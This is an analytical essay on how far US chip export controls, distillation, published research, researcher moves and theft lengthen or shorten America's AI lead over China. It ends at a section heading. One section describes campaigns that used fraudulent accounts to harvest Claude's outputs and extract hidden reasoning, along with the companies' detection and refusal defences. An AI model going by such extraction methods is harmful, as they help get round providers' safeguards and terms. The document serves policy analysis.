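One month is much less than the six in the title of ChinaTalk's analysis of the rule, but the two numbers measure different things. ChinaTalk estimates how much later Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In its model, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule blocks adds slightly over a month to this delay, as of late 2028. A six-month delay therefore implies that the rule blocks somewhat more than half of the rented compute.

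A delay in compute causes a shorter delay in capability, because algorithms keep improving while the follower waits for chips. If China's compute would have doubled every year, a six-month delay leaves it with 29% less, which sets its models back 1.5 months at g = 15. If its compute would have quadrupled every year, the same delay leaves it with half as much and sets its models back about three months. ChinaTalk also expects the gap in models to be narrower than the gap in compute. On these numbers, the November rule adds between one and three months of model lead by 2028 if the Bureau enforces it.

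The discussion so far covers only closing gaps in the controls. Calculating all of D requires the compute ratio that would exist without controls, and spending is the best available guide to it. Without controls, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips at roughly the price American companies pay, so their share of compute would roughly match their share of spending.

In April 2026 Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of $650 billion for the year. Goldman Sachs expected Chinese internet firms to invest $70 billion in data centres in 2026, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog and so a weak source. The first figure is 9.3 times the second. At g = 15, a ratio of 9.3 is worth 9.9 months and a ratio of 16 is worth 12.3, so denial adds 2.4 months. At g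 = 5 it adds 4.1 months.

Other spending figures give larger estimates. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, a ratio of 4.5. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. If the ratio without controls were 4 and the controls had raised it to 16, denial would have added 6.1 months at g = 15.

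That last sum probably mixes two scales, because the 4 is a ratio between whole industries and the 16 is a ratio between leading developers. It is fairer to use Epoch's customs-based estimate that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of 7.2. Going from 4 to 7.2 adds 2.6 months. This is close to the earlier 2.4 months partly by luck, since the figures cover different years and Epoch's estimate excludes compute that China rents abroad.

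Chinese spending is also lower than it would be without controls, because companies can't invest in chips they can't get. That makes the no-controls ratio too high and the estimate of D too low. But money would limit Chinese developers even in an open market, because China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Anthropic, which competes with these firms and benefits from the controls, calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes Chinese progress to talent, loopholes and distillation.

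By these calculations, the controls in force before November produce a gross D of two to three months at g = 15, and six months at most. The new rule would add about a month if it works. Even six months is much less than the 13-month lead that defenders of the controls often cite. Most of that lead would exist without the controls, because American companies spend far more.

### How well the formula holds up

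With R = 16, the formula gives a lead of about a year, whereas the measured lead in Epoch AI's series averages seven months. IFP attributes the difference to distillation. But a ratio of about 5, the figure the AI Futures Project uses for America's total advantage, would produce a seven-month lead at g = 15 without any copying. We can't tell from the seven-month average alone whether the follower is copying a great deal or has more compute than analysts think.

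The size of a compute advantage depends on whose compute one compares. The AI Futures Project argues that the amount in a single project matters more than the national total. It estimates that OpenAI has 5% to 10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%, a ratio of 5 to 10, which is worth 7 to 10 months. It puts Google's share at about 15%, though Google does not use all of it for AI. Single sites also differ widely. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which is a ratio of about 14.

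A country can change this ratio without more chips by pooling the ones it has. By ChinaTalk's spring count, China had more than an eighth of the world's compute, a larger share than OpenAI's. If Beijing had put all of it into one project, no single American developer would have had much of a compute advantage, and the formula would predict little or no lead. That is an extreme case, because the chips are scattered across several countries, many are slower domestic designs that are hard to combine, and China's technology companies would have to give up the compute behind their own products. Still, denial protects the lead less well against a government willing to concentrate its chips.

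Comparing only the compute used for final training runs can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that developers use most of their compute for experiments. Even MiniMax and Z.ai, which could copy what others have already tested, use much more for experiments than for final runs. Epoch estimated that training DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the compute used to train OpenAI's o1, though its o1 figure is speculative. At g = 15, the formula predicts a 10-month lead from a tenfold compute ratio, but R1 came out only 4.3 months after o1. Reasoning models were new, and the first steps in a new method usually take the least compute to repeat, so the formula probably overstates the lead just after a breakthrough.

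Denial could also add more than the table shows, because a developer short of compute tests fewer ideas. If it then finds fewer improvements of its own and is slow to learn about the leader's, its algorithms fall behind as well as its chips, which moves the answer towards the g = 5 column.

The formula fits better over longer periods. If R and g are both steady, the lead should be steady too. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch essay, guesses that the overall compute gap has not changed much and that this explains why the capabilities gap hasn't either. He calls this a weak guess, partly because the best models on each side are not always the ones that used the most compute.

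Rented compute's share of total supply understates how much Chinese developers depend on it. Rented clusters are larger than domestic ones and hold better chips, so ChinaTalk estimates that they provide about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. Losing that third adds 1.8 months at g = 15, half a month more than losing a quarter.

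Individual developers may rely even more on renting. Chris McGuire notes in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion that the White House said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of having used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those developers could only rent or smuggle. Losing half its usable compute overnight would set a developer back about three months.

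The delay in sending data over long distances doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk, in a spring study, gave it as a reason to doubt that they could. In training, the heavy traffic flows between chips inside the data centre, and a developer needs to move its data there only once. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, intending to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

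Enforcement against smuggling also takes time to have the full effect shown in the table, because it stops new chips from entering China but doesn't remove those already there. Suppose smuggled chips are a fifth of the stock, the whole stock would double each year, and smuggling stops completely. A year later China has 10% less compute than it would have had, which is worth half a month rather than the full month in the table. After two years the loss is 15%, worth about 0.7 months.

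Developers can lose access to rented chips faster, but the effect on the models they release would still take months to appear. Existing providers have until mid-February 2027 to get their licences. Epoch uses three months as a plausible length for a training run, and developers then need time to test and release the model. Some Chinese releases are already late, but the first models trained entirely under the new rule are unlikely to appear before summer 2027.

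## How distillation shortens the lead

By the Institute for Progress's figures, American developers should be about 13 months ahead, but their measured lead has averaged seven. Most explanations of the shortfall involve *fast-following*, which means staying close behind a leader by using what it has already discovered or built. American companies and officials complain most about one form of fast-following, distillation. Available estimates suggest that Chinese developers gain three to six and a half months from it, though nobody has measured the gain directly.

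### How a developer copies a capability

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) traces distillation to 2015, when Google researchers developed it for image and speech recognition. A large model, the teacher, produces answers, and a smaller one, the student, learns to give similar ones. Companies still distill their own models because small models cost less to run. Google's fast Gemini Flash models, for example, learned from larger Gemini models. The present dispute is about companies that use a competitor's model as the teacher, in violation of its owner's terms.

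To distil a language model, a developer first sends the teacher model many tasks in the subjects where it wants the student model to improve. It records the answers and, if available, the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that the teacher writes before answering. It then trains the student to predict this text word by word, much as the student earlier learned to predict text from the internet. Finally, it trains the student without the teacher, using reinforcement learning (RL). The student attempts many problems whose solutions a computer can check, and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct solutions.

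The copied material makes this practice more productive. The Center for a New American Security's paper *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a student that has imitated good solutions can solve more of the practice problems, so it learns from harder examples. The paper also describes uses that involve no imitation, such as having the teacher remove errors from the training data or grade the student's attempts. Grading needs a strong model for tasks such as converting a whole program into another coding language without breaking any of its features.

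Distillation saves a follower the most compute where the leader used the most to learn, which for the newest skills is in RL. Suppose the leader's model at first needs a hundred tries, on average, to solve a certain kind of problem. Once it has learned to solve such problems reliably, a follower can get a worked solution with a single request. American firms now use more than half of their compute for RL and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A follower can therefore skip a larger part of the leader's work than it could two years ago.

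### What R1 taught smaller models

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its own model. It used the outputs of its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models, including four versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME (a hard American school mathematics competition), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA (multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science).

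| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student has a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters, the ones a model uses for each word (R1 stores many more). It still solved 84% of the MATH problems, but its AIME score was nearly two-thirds lower than R1's, and its GPQA score was only somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing. A small model can learn a way of working through problems, but it can store less knowledge.

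The table doesn't show how much the students gained, since they had some ability before training on R1's output. Hindustan Times cites a study, published in July by the Association for Computational Linguistics, in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples written by the company's strongest model.

Epoch also converted the gains into compute saved in pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from general text. Without distillation, a developer would need several times as much pre-training compute to match the students' scores on GPQA and at least a hundred times as much on MATH. Anson Ho of Epoch finds the large gap between the two tests suspicious and doubts that either number reflects a student's general ability.

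Ho looked for models that kept up across many benchmarks. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several of them while using a sixth as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Its developers also used other techniques, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them, yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse at recalling facts. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation gives a follower the equivalent of several times as much compute, but probably not ten times.

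### From saved compute to months

If distillation helps the follower as much as having k times its compute would, it shortens the lead by ln k / ln g years, where g is again the yearly growth factor of the leader's effective compute. At g = 15, distillation shortens the lead by 4.9 months if k = 3 and by 10.2 months if k = 10.

Distillation shortens the 13-month lead by about 6.5 months, according to an Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate reported by ChinaTalk. IFP calibrated the estimate on the little evidence available, including the R1 experiments. 80,000 Hours compares the gain to having four times as many chips. This agrees with the formula, in which the lead depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, so a follower with one-sixteenth of the leader's compute halves its lag by quadrupling its compute.

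Subtracting 6.5 from 13 gives roughly the measured lead, but this is weak confirmation because a smaller compute ratio would explain the same lead without any copying. The R1 experiments also differ from what Chinese developers do with American models, since DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, while a company copying a closed American model often gets only the answer and a summary of that reasoning. DeepSeek's student models were also small, and the saving could be larger or smaller for a frontier-size student.

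American spending on RL offers a rough check on the factor of four. A follower that skipped only its RL would save about half of its compute, which is worth three months. To cut its compute fourfold, it would have to skip three-quarters of the total, including much of its pre-training or its experiments. Chinese developers can't even skip all of their RL. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, whom Ho cites, points out that a model usually needs large-scale trial and error of its own to reason well across many kinds of task.

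The estimate from Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington is slightly lower than IFP's. He thinks that without distillation the Chinese lag, which Hindustan Times puts at three to six months, could almost double. A ChinaTalk essay gives a higher estimate than IFP, but it covers everything Chinese developers gain by following the leaders, including cheaper training data and published ideas. For distillation alone, IFP's 6.5 months seems better treated as the top of the range than the middle.

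### What the American companies allege

Anthropic published the most detailed early accusation of distillation on 23 February 2026. It reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. According to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and concentrated on coding tasks that the model carries out by itself over many steps.

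Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked solutions that, according to an Epoch estimate, DeepSeek had R1 imitate during its training. CNAS exaggerates when it says the copied material would exceed that by orders of magnitude even when divided among three companies. An equal third would be 8 to 21 times as much, and the companies did not get equal shares. It is still a lot of data for this stage of training.

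In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House later said Moonshot had also trained Kimi K3 on data illicitly obtained from American developers, as Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations.

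In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba collected 151 million of them in a campaign that targeted software engineering and other long tasks. The total is eleven times the one Anthropic reported in February, although better detection could explain some of the rise.

These figures come from the companies' own records, which outsiders can't check, and the companies have a commercial interest in the matter. Anthropic sells models that compete with cheap Chinese ones, and it wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal, as AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports. The number of messages is also a poor measure of their value. Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, notes that developers mostly use another company's model for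 the dull work of cleaning and refining data they already have. He judges the effect of the three campaigns reported in February "very mixed".

According to Ahmed, several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their advances. *United States vs China*, by the investment writer Shayne Heffernan (2026), reports that China's embassy called the charges against Moonshot "entirely unfounded". A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic used its February announcement to defend chip export controls. The writer of the newsletter Interconnect, who visited the three developers accused in February, objects that people in Washington have turned an accusation against three companies into one against a whole country. Anthropic's September report named more firms, which weakens that objection somewhat. Few Chinese researchers think distillation is wrong, because American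 developers trained their own models on text they took from the internet without paying.

### The defences of October 2026

Until this autumn, Chinese developers could also extract some of the American models' reasoning through a weakness that came to light in August. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved to close it. They hide their models' full reasoning and run programs that look for attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model identifies as distillation and refuses. It says early evidence shows that distillers now harvest 90% to 99% less data. OpenAI reports that testers it asked to recover hidden reasoning succeeded less than 1% of the time, down from 54%.

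Anthropic might give up 5% to 7% of its revenue as a result, so it probably believes its own warnings. That doesn't show the defences work as well as the company says, and Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways round them.

Even if the 99% figure is right, Chinese developers would lose much less than 99% of the benefit. If September's messages were as long as February's, 180 million of them would contain 1.7 trillion to 4.5 trillion tokens. One per cent of that is 17 billion to 45 billion, three to seven times the 6.4 billion that went into R1. But the remaining data would be worth less without the reasoning, and Ahmed cites a report that DeepSeek is now struggling with this problem.

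Hiding the reasoning protects some skills better than others. When a model solves a mathematics problem, the answer may be a single number, and nearly all the useful information is in the steps. When it writes software for a customer, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's machine, so the customer sees every action. ChinaTalk argues that a Chinese developer can train on these actions, use tests to check the code, and add its own RL. Researchers have also taught a model to guess plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the guesses improved dramatically. Coding matters most for automating AI research, and it is also the skill Chinese developers appear to have copied most.

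A developer can fully protect a model from distillation only by keeping outsiders from using it. Companies could withhold their strongest models or sell them only to selected customers, but they would lose revenue. Withholding a model also delays copying. Once a model is public, a follower still has to collect data, train its own model for perhaps three months, then test and release it. Even a very good copier would therefore trail the leader's public models by about four months, which is also the smallest gap in Epoch AI's series.

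### Whether a copier can overtake

ChinaTalk prefers "drafting" to "distillation" as the term for everything a follower gains from being behind. A cyclist riding close behind the leader meets less wind and can keep the same pace with much less effort. Hindustan Times instead compares Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Unlike the water-skier, a cyclist who has saved energy behind the leader often wins the sprint.

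Through distillation, a student model can learn only skills its teacher already has. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, gave this reason in July when he told his staff not to distil other companies' models. According to a paraphrase in the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and that surpassing the leader would be difficult. He accepted that ByteDance would fall behind for a while. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, had warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it moved from imitation to originality.

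A developer that saves resources through distillation can put them into its own research. Ho, at Epoch, notes that catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader later, for instance after a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. A student model can also surpass its teacher at a particular skill by practising that skill after distillation. Noah Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, offers Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example in cybersecurity. That claim comes from a personal blog, and the UK's AI Security Institute later found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. A Chinese developer might therefore lead in one skill for a time, but distillation is unlikely to put it ahead overall.

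### How much Chinese progress is homegrown

The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, thinks most of China's AI progress is copied. Its paper *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* suggests that developers across China have changed from researchers into "industrial-scale distillation outfits". Its main evidence is that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. The group argues that a regular cycle of copying and releasing explains this better than independent invention does. But a steady ratio of American to Chinese compute also produces a steady lag, so the lag doesn't favour either explanation.

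CNAS infers that distillation helps the accused companies, because they compete in a cut-throat market and would be unlikely to spend so much effort on a method that didn't work. CNAS adds that China has a weak industry supplying the expert-written data and practice tasks that American developers buy, which suggests that Chinese companies get some of this material from American models. These are good reasons to think distillation matters, but they don't show how much.

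Beren (2026), in the blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, rejects the claim that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without access to American models. Beren agrees that outputs from frontier models give a student model an excellent start in reasoning but considers them far from the main driver. Toner told the Senate that other factors matter at least as much as distillation, including real innovation by Chinese engineers and other forms of theft. She also said that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot reproduce a whole model.

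Chinese developers do plenty of original research. DeepSeek invented Multi-head Latent Attention, a technique that makes models more efficient, and AI Under Heaven credits Chinese developers with leading the world in this kind of research. Judging by papers at the main AI conference, more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though many work in America.

Much of this disagreement disappears when the effect of losing distillation is measured in months. IFP estimates that it would roughly double the lag, from about seven months to 13. After that one-time setback, Chinese models would keep improving at a pace that depends on Chinese compute and research. Beren's claim that progress would continue is therefore compatible with IFP's claim that losing distillation would account for about half of the expected gap. The setback would last longer if Chinese developers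 had neglected their own RL systems while copying, as Zhang seems to fear.

Outsiders can't determine how much distillation shortens the lead. CNAS explains that a direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need data that analysts don't have. Test scores don't help much either, because Chinese models come closer to American ones in science, mathematics and coding than in abstract puzzles, which could mean that those skills are easier to copy or that Chinese developers prioritized more useful ones. Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict models further. By contrast, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, single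 out distillation among the things China gets from America because its influence is plausibly large and developers can do something about it.

### How distillation and chip denial affect each other

Distillation partly makes up for a shortage of chips. The teacher model runs on American hardware, so the follower doesn't have to use its own scarce compute to generate training data. Subtracting IFP's 6.5 months from the two or three months that chip denial adds does not necessarily mean that denial achieves nothing.

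That calculation is wrong, because developers would also distil if they had more chips. If distillation multiplies a follower's effective compute by four whether or not there are controls, then at g = 15 it cuts the lead from 12.3 months to 6.1 with controls and a 16-fold compute ratio. Without controls, at the 9.3-fold ratio estimated from spending, it cuts the lead from 9.9 months to 3.7. Distillation shortens the lead, but D, the part that denial adds, stays at 2.4 months.

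Denial loses some of its effect only if it makes developers copy more than they otherwise would. If the shortage raised the saving from threefold to fourfold, Chinese developers would recover 1.3 of the 2.4 months. There is some evidence that shortages do increase copying. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that a lack of chips and good data had led some Chinese companies to distil Claude instead of building their own infrastructure. ByteDance, which has plenty of revenue from other products, can afford to stop distilling. But Alibaba has better access to chips than most Chinese developers, and Anthropic accuses it of by far the largest distillation campaign. Companies also copy because it is quick and cheap, so deducting up to a month from D seems more reasonable than deducting 6.5.

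Compute denial would achieve less if the America First Policy Institute were right about the cycle of copying and releasing. If a follower's lag were simply the length of that cycle, taking away some of its chips would not extend the lead until the follower had too few to finish each round on time. The delays that Tencent and Z.ai reportedly suffered after the November rule suggest that some developers have reached that point.

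Blocking distillation completely might add three to six and a half months to the lead, which is more than the controls in force before November probably added. It would also force Chinese developers to do more of the RL themselves, just as renting chips becomes harder. Ahmed's nine-month projection assumes the new defences hold. The defences and the chip-rental rule came within weeks of each other, so if the lag grows in 2027, analysts will find it hard to tell how much of the growth chip denial caused.

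## How published research, staff moves and theft shorten the lead

A Chinese developer that could no longer distil American models could still learn how Americans build them by reading their papers, hiring their researchers, buying the training material they use, or stealing their files. Chip controls don't directly stop any of this, though they can limit what the developer does with the ideas it gets.

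### Learning that something works

Biology offers a well-documented example of fast copying. In late 2020 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2, its AI system for predicting protein shapes, was far better than its rivals, but it did not publish the details until 15 July 2021. On the same day a small academic team published its own system, RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI notes that the academics knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not its exact architecture or how Google DeepMind had trained it. They came fairly close within seven months, with RoseTTAFold scoring 80% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

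The work took only 64 chips for four weeks, which Epoch estimates was about half the compute used for AlphaFold 2. A frontier language model takes vastly more, so this case shows how fast an idea spreads when compute is not the obstacle.

A follower saves effort because it knows what to look for. If one research direction in ten works and each takes the same effort to test, the leader tests five or six on average to find the right one, while the follower tests only that one. Anson Ho of Epoch calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the barrier that other runners broke soon after Roger Bannister did in 1954. OpenAI's o1 had this effect on reasoning models, and several other developers, including DeepSeek, released their own within months. Ho has heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before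 the announcement, which would make the true delays longer than the release dates suggest.

### How much developers still publish

American companies now reveal much less about their methods. Chan (2026) told the House committee that they had cut back on sharing cutting-edge findings as compute grew more expensive. Developers released 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 without their training code, according to Analytics Drift's summary of Stanford University's AI Index. An index of how much developers disclose fell from 58 to 40 in a year. AlgeriaTech reports from the same research that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have also stopped disclosing how much data they train on and how long they train.

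This kind of secrecy hides the method, but anyone who uses a new model can see what it does. To avoid the four-minute-mile effect as well, a developer would have to keep the model to itself.

Chinese developers publish more than American ones, so ideas also flow to the Americans. Chan says American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers and technical reports. One such innovation, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, reduces the computing and memory a model needs to relate the words of a text to one another. Z.ai has adopted it, and American developers are free to do the same.

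Releasing a model's weights (its parameters) gives away more than publishing a paper, because a company that downloads them can adapt the model without repeating the training run. Jin and colleagues found that scientists in the two countries use Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, and that Chinese developers have also made extensive use of American ones. But the strongest American models are closed, so open weights now do little to bring China's best developers closer to the frontier. They do help weaker Chinese developers catch up with stronger ones, as well as American start-ups, many of which build on Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen.

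Chip controls may even encourage sharing. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied public code repositories for language models to work on them. Weekly copying rose by 0.143 per repository among Chinese developers around major American policy announcements, and by 0.012 among American developers. The timing suggests that developers were reacting to the controls, but doesn't prove it.

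### What researchers take with them

Researchers who change employer bring knowledge that papers leave out. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), calls this tacit knowledge and gives the example of knowing which research questions are most useful. A new recruit can also warn colleagues about failed experiments, which companies seldom publish.

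Wu Yonghui, a former Google vice-president who helped develop Gemini, now heads AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist. Three headhunting firms moved more than 30 researchers from America to China in a year, up from a handful the year before, according to a Financial Times report summarised in VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời*. The total is probably higher, because other researchers move without these firms' help.

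Still, most Chinese researchers already working in America have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. But a few departures can matter a great deal, since the ten include Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, and two people who took leading roles at Chinese technology giants.

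The bigger change is among younger researchers, who increasingly never leave China, according to studies of authors at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, produced the 2019 and 2022 figures that Sheehan and Zhuang report, and The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from 2025.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | nearly half | half |
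| Work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Work at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Stayed in China, of those with Chinese first degrees | about a third | 58% | 68% |

The Economist warns that the conference figures may overstate China's share, because Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion while many of America's best researchers work in companies that publish little. Even so, the table fits what researchers have found about individual companies. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had a foreign degree. The Hoover Institution traced the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that 145 of the 271 with known careers had never studied or held a post outside China.

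Hoover also found that 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. That figure is weak evidence of how many Chinese researchers leave America, because anyone who wrote a DeepSeek paper was likely to be working in China already. Researchers who stayed in China didn't bring American know-how home, but they make China better at finding its own ideas, which would shorten the lead even if nobody copied anything.

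The number of AI researchers and developers moving to America has also fallen, by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This implies that the flow had fallen by only about 45% before last year. More researchers still enter the country than leave it, according to Fortune (2026).

American AI companies usually pay more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI puts the salary of a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But Chinese companies offer much more to the people they want most. A Beijing headhunter told Mint that some clients let him match or beat Silicon Valley pay (*China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*). The top packages in China reach 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's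 Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). By comparison, Meta offered some researchers packages worth $100 million in 2025.

### Whether scarce chips push researchers out of China

If researchers left China to find compute, denial would deprive the follower of staff as well as computing power. At least one company, the start-up MiroMind, arranged work visas in Japan and Singapore for some of its researchers so that it could use computing power there, according to The Business Times' *归国者* ("The Returnees"). The arrangement became politically sensitive after Beijing investigated Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore with 40 core technical staff. MiroMind has since separated its Chinese and foreign operations.

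Few others seem to have left for the same reason. Founders who returned to China told Wu, in *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars*, that it was easier to build a company there despite tight limits on computing power. The November rule on renting chips gives Chinese companies less reason to post staff abroad, because it covers any company with a Chinese ultimate parent. From 15 September 2026, Beijing also required key AI staff, mainly at Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in 24 Kanal's *Ведущие китайские инженеры в области ИИ больше не могут выезжать за границу*.

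Scarce chips may be changing what researchers do inside China. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews says only about a dozen Chinese companies can keep paying for heavy pre-training, and more engineers are moving into applications. He doesn't blame the chip controls, but costly compute would push engineers the same way. Almost 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI research team in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. Moves like these spread know-how among Chinese developers but bring in nothing new from America.

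### Bought training material and stolen files

Developers also buy knowledge in the form of training environments, which are sets of practice tasks with a program that checks the answers. A supplier must recover the cost of building an environment from its first customers, but a second copy costs almost nothing to make. A follower that waits a few months can expect to pay less or find a free imitation. ChinaTalk lists cheaper training data among the benefits of following. Companies rarely publish what they pay, so the size of the saving is a guess. Chip controls do not stop the purchase, but the buyer still needs compute to use the environment, because its model has to attempt each task many times.

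Theft is harder to assess, because the best thefts leave no public record. The clearest court case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a San Francisco jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The files covered Google's AI chips and the surrounding computing systems, but included no finished model. American officials also suspect that a female Chinese agent cultivated Nvidia's chief executive, according to a New York Times report cited by 80,000 Hours. The news agency AFP could not verify that the woman was a spy, the Straits Times reports.

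Sheehan and Zhuang report that many of the high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers in America collapsed under further investigation. Times Higher Education links the investigations to the faster departure of Chinese scholars after 2018. A clumsy campaign against theft can therefore push researchers to take their know-how to China legally.

Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer built a model from stolen American weights. A developer that did so would skip both the research and the training run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte hard drive. The thief would have the stolen model's capabilities at once, but would need chips to run it for many users. The leader would regain its lead with its next release unless the thief stole that model too.

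### Why copied ideas cannot close the whole gap

Suppose a new idea reaches the follower m months after the leader starts to use it. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the delay lowers the follower's effective compute, and the formula for the lead becomes

lead in months = (12 × ln R + m × ln 3) / ln g.

With a 16-fold compute ratio and g = 15, the lead is 12.3 months plus 0.4 months for each month the leader's algorithms take to reach the follower. A seven-month delay, as with AlphaFold 2, gives a lead of 15 months. If the follower's algorithms were always as old as its models, the lead would be about 21 months. Papers, recruits and stolen methods can therefore shorten the lead by up to eight months, but not to less than 12.3 months. The measured lead is shorter than that, so distillation or a smaller compute ratio must account for the difference.

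Compute denial adds the same number of months to the lead however fast ideas spread, because it works through R. Even when an idea spreads immediately, the follower doesn't benefit until it has got the idea working and trained a new model with it. The training alone takes about three months.

The leader also gains from these channels, which weakens the argument that they favour the follower. American developers read Chinese papers, and Meta has hired engineers from Alibaba. Some improvements help the leader more when both sides adopt them. Ho's example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older designs grows with training compute.

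Economists have tried to measure how much companies gain from each other's research. Ho cites an estimate that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms in similar technologies raise their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor stand-in for AI capability, but an effect of that size is unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

A lead based on a secret method will probably last less than a year, and much less once customers can see the results. One based on scale lasts as long as the difference in compute does, so chips are a better target for controls than papers or people. The exception is when someone steals the model weights, which would give the thief the results of the leader's compute. A government that relies on denying chips therefore has a strong reason to make sure its own developers guard their weights.

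## How long denial lasts and what it costs

Denying chips to China lengthens the American lead only while China can't buy or make enough of them. The *durability* of denial is the number of years for which the compute ratio stays high enough to give the lead in question. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the ratio that a lead of m months requires:

R = g^(m/12).

At g = 15, a seven-month lead requires a ratio of 4.9, a one-year lead 15 and a two-year lead 225. The same controls can therefore sustain a short lead but not a long one. How long they can do so depends mostly on how many AI chips China can make for itself.

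### What limits Chinese chip production

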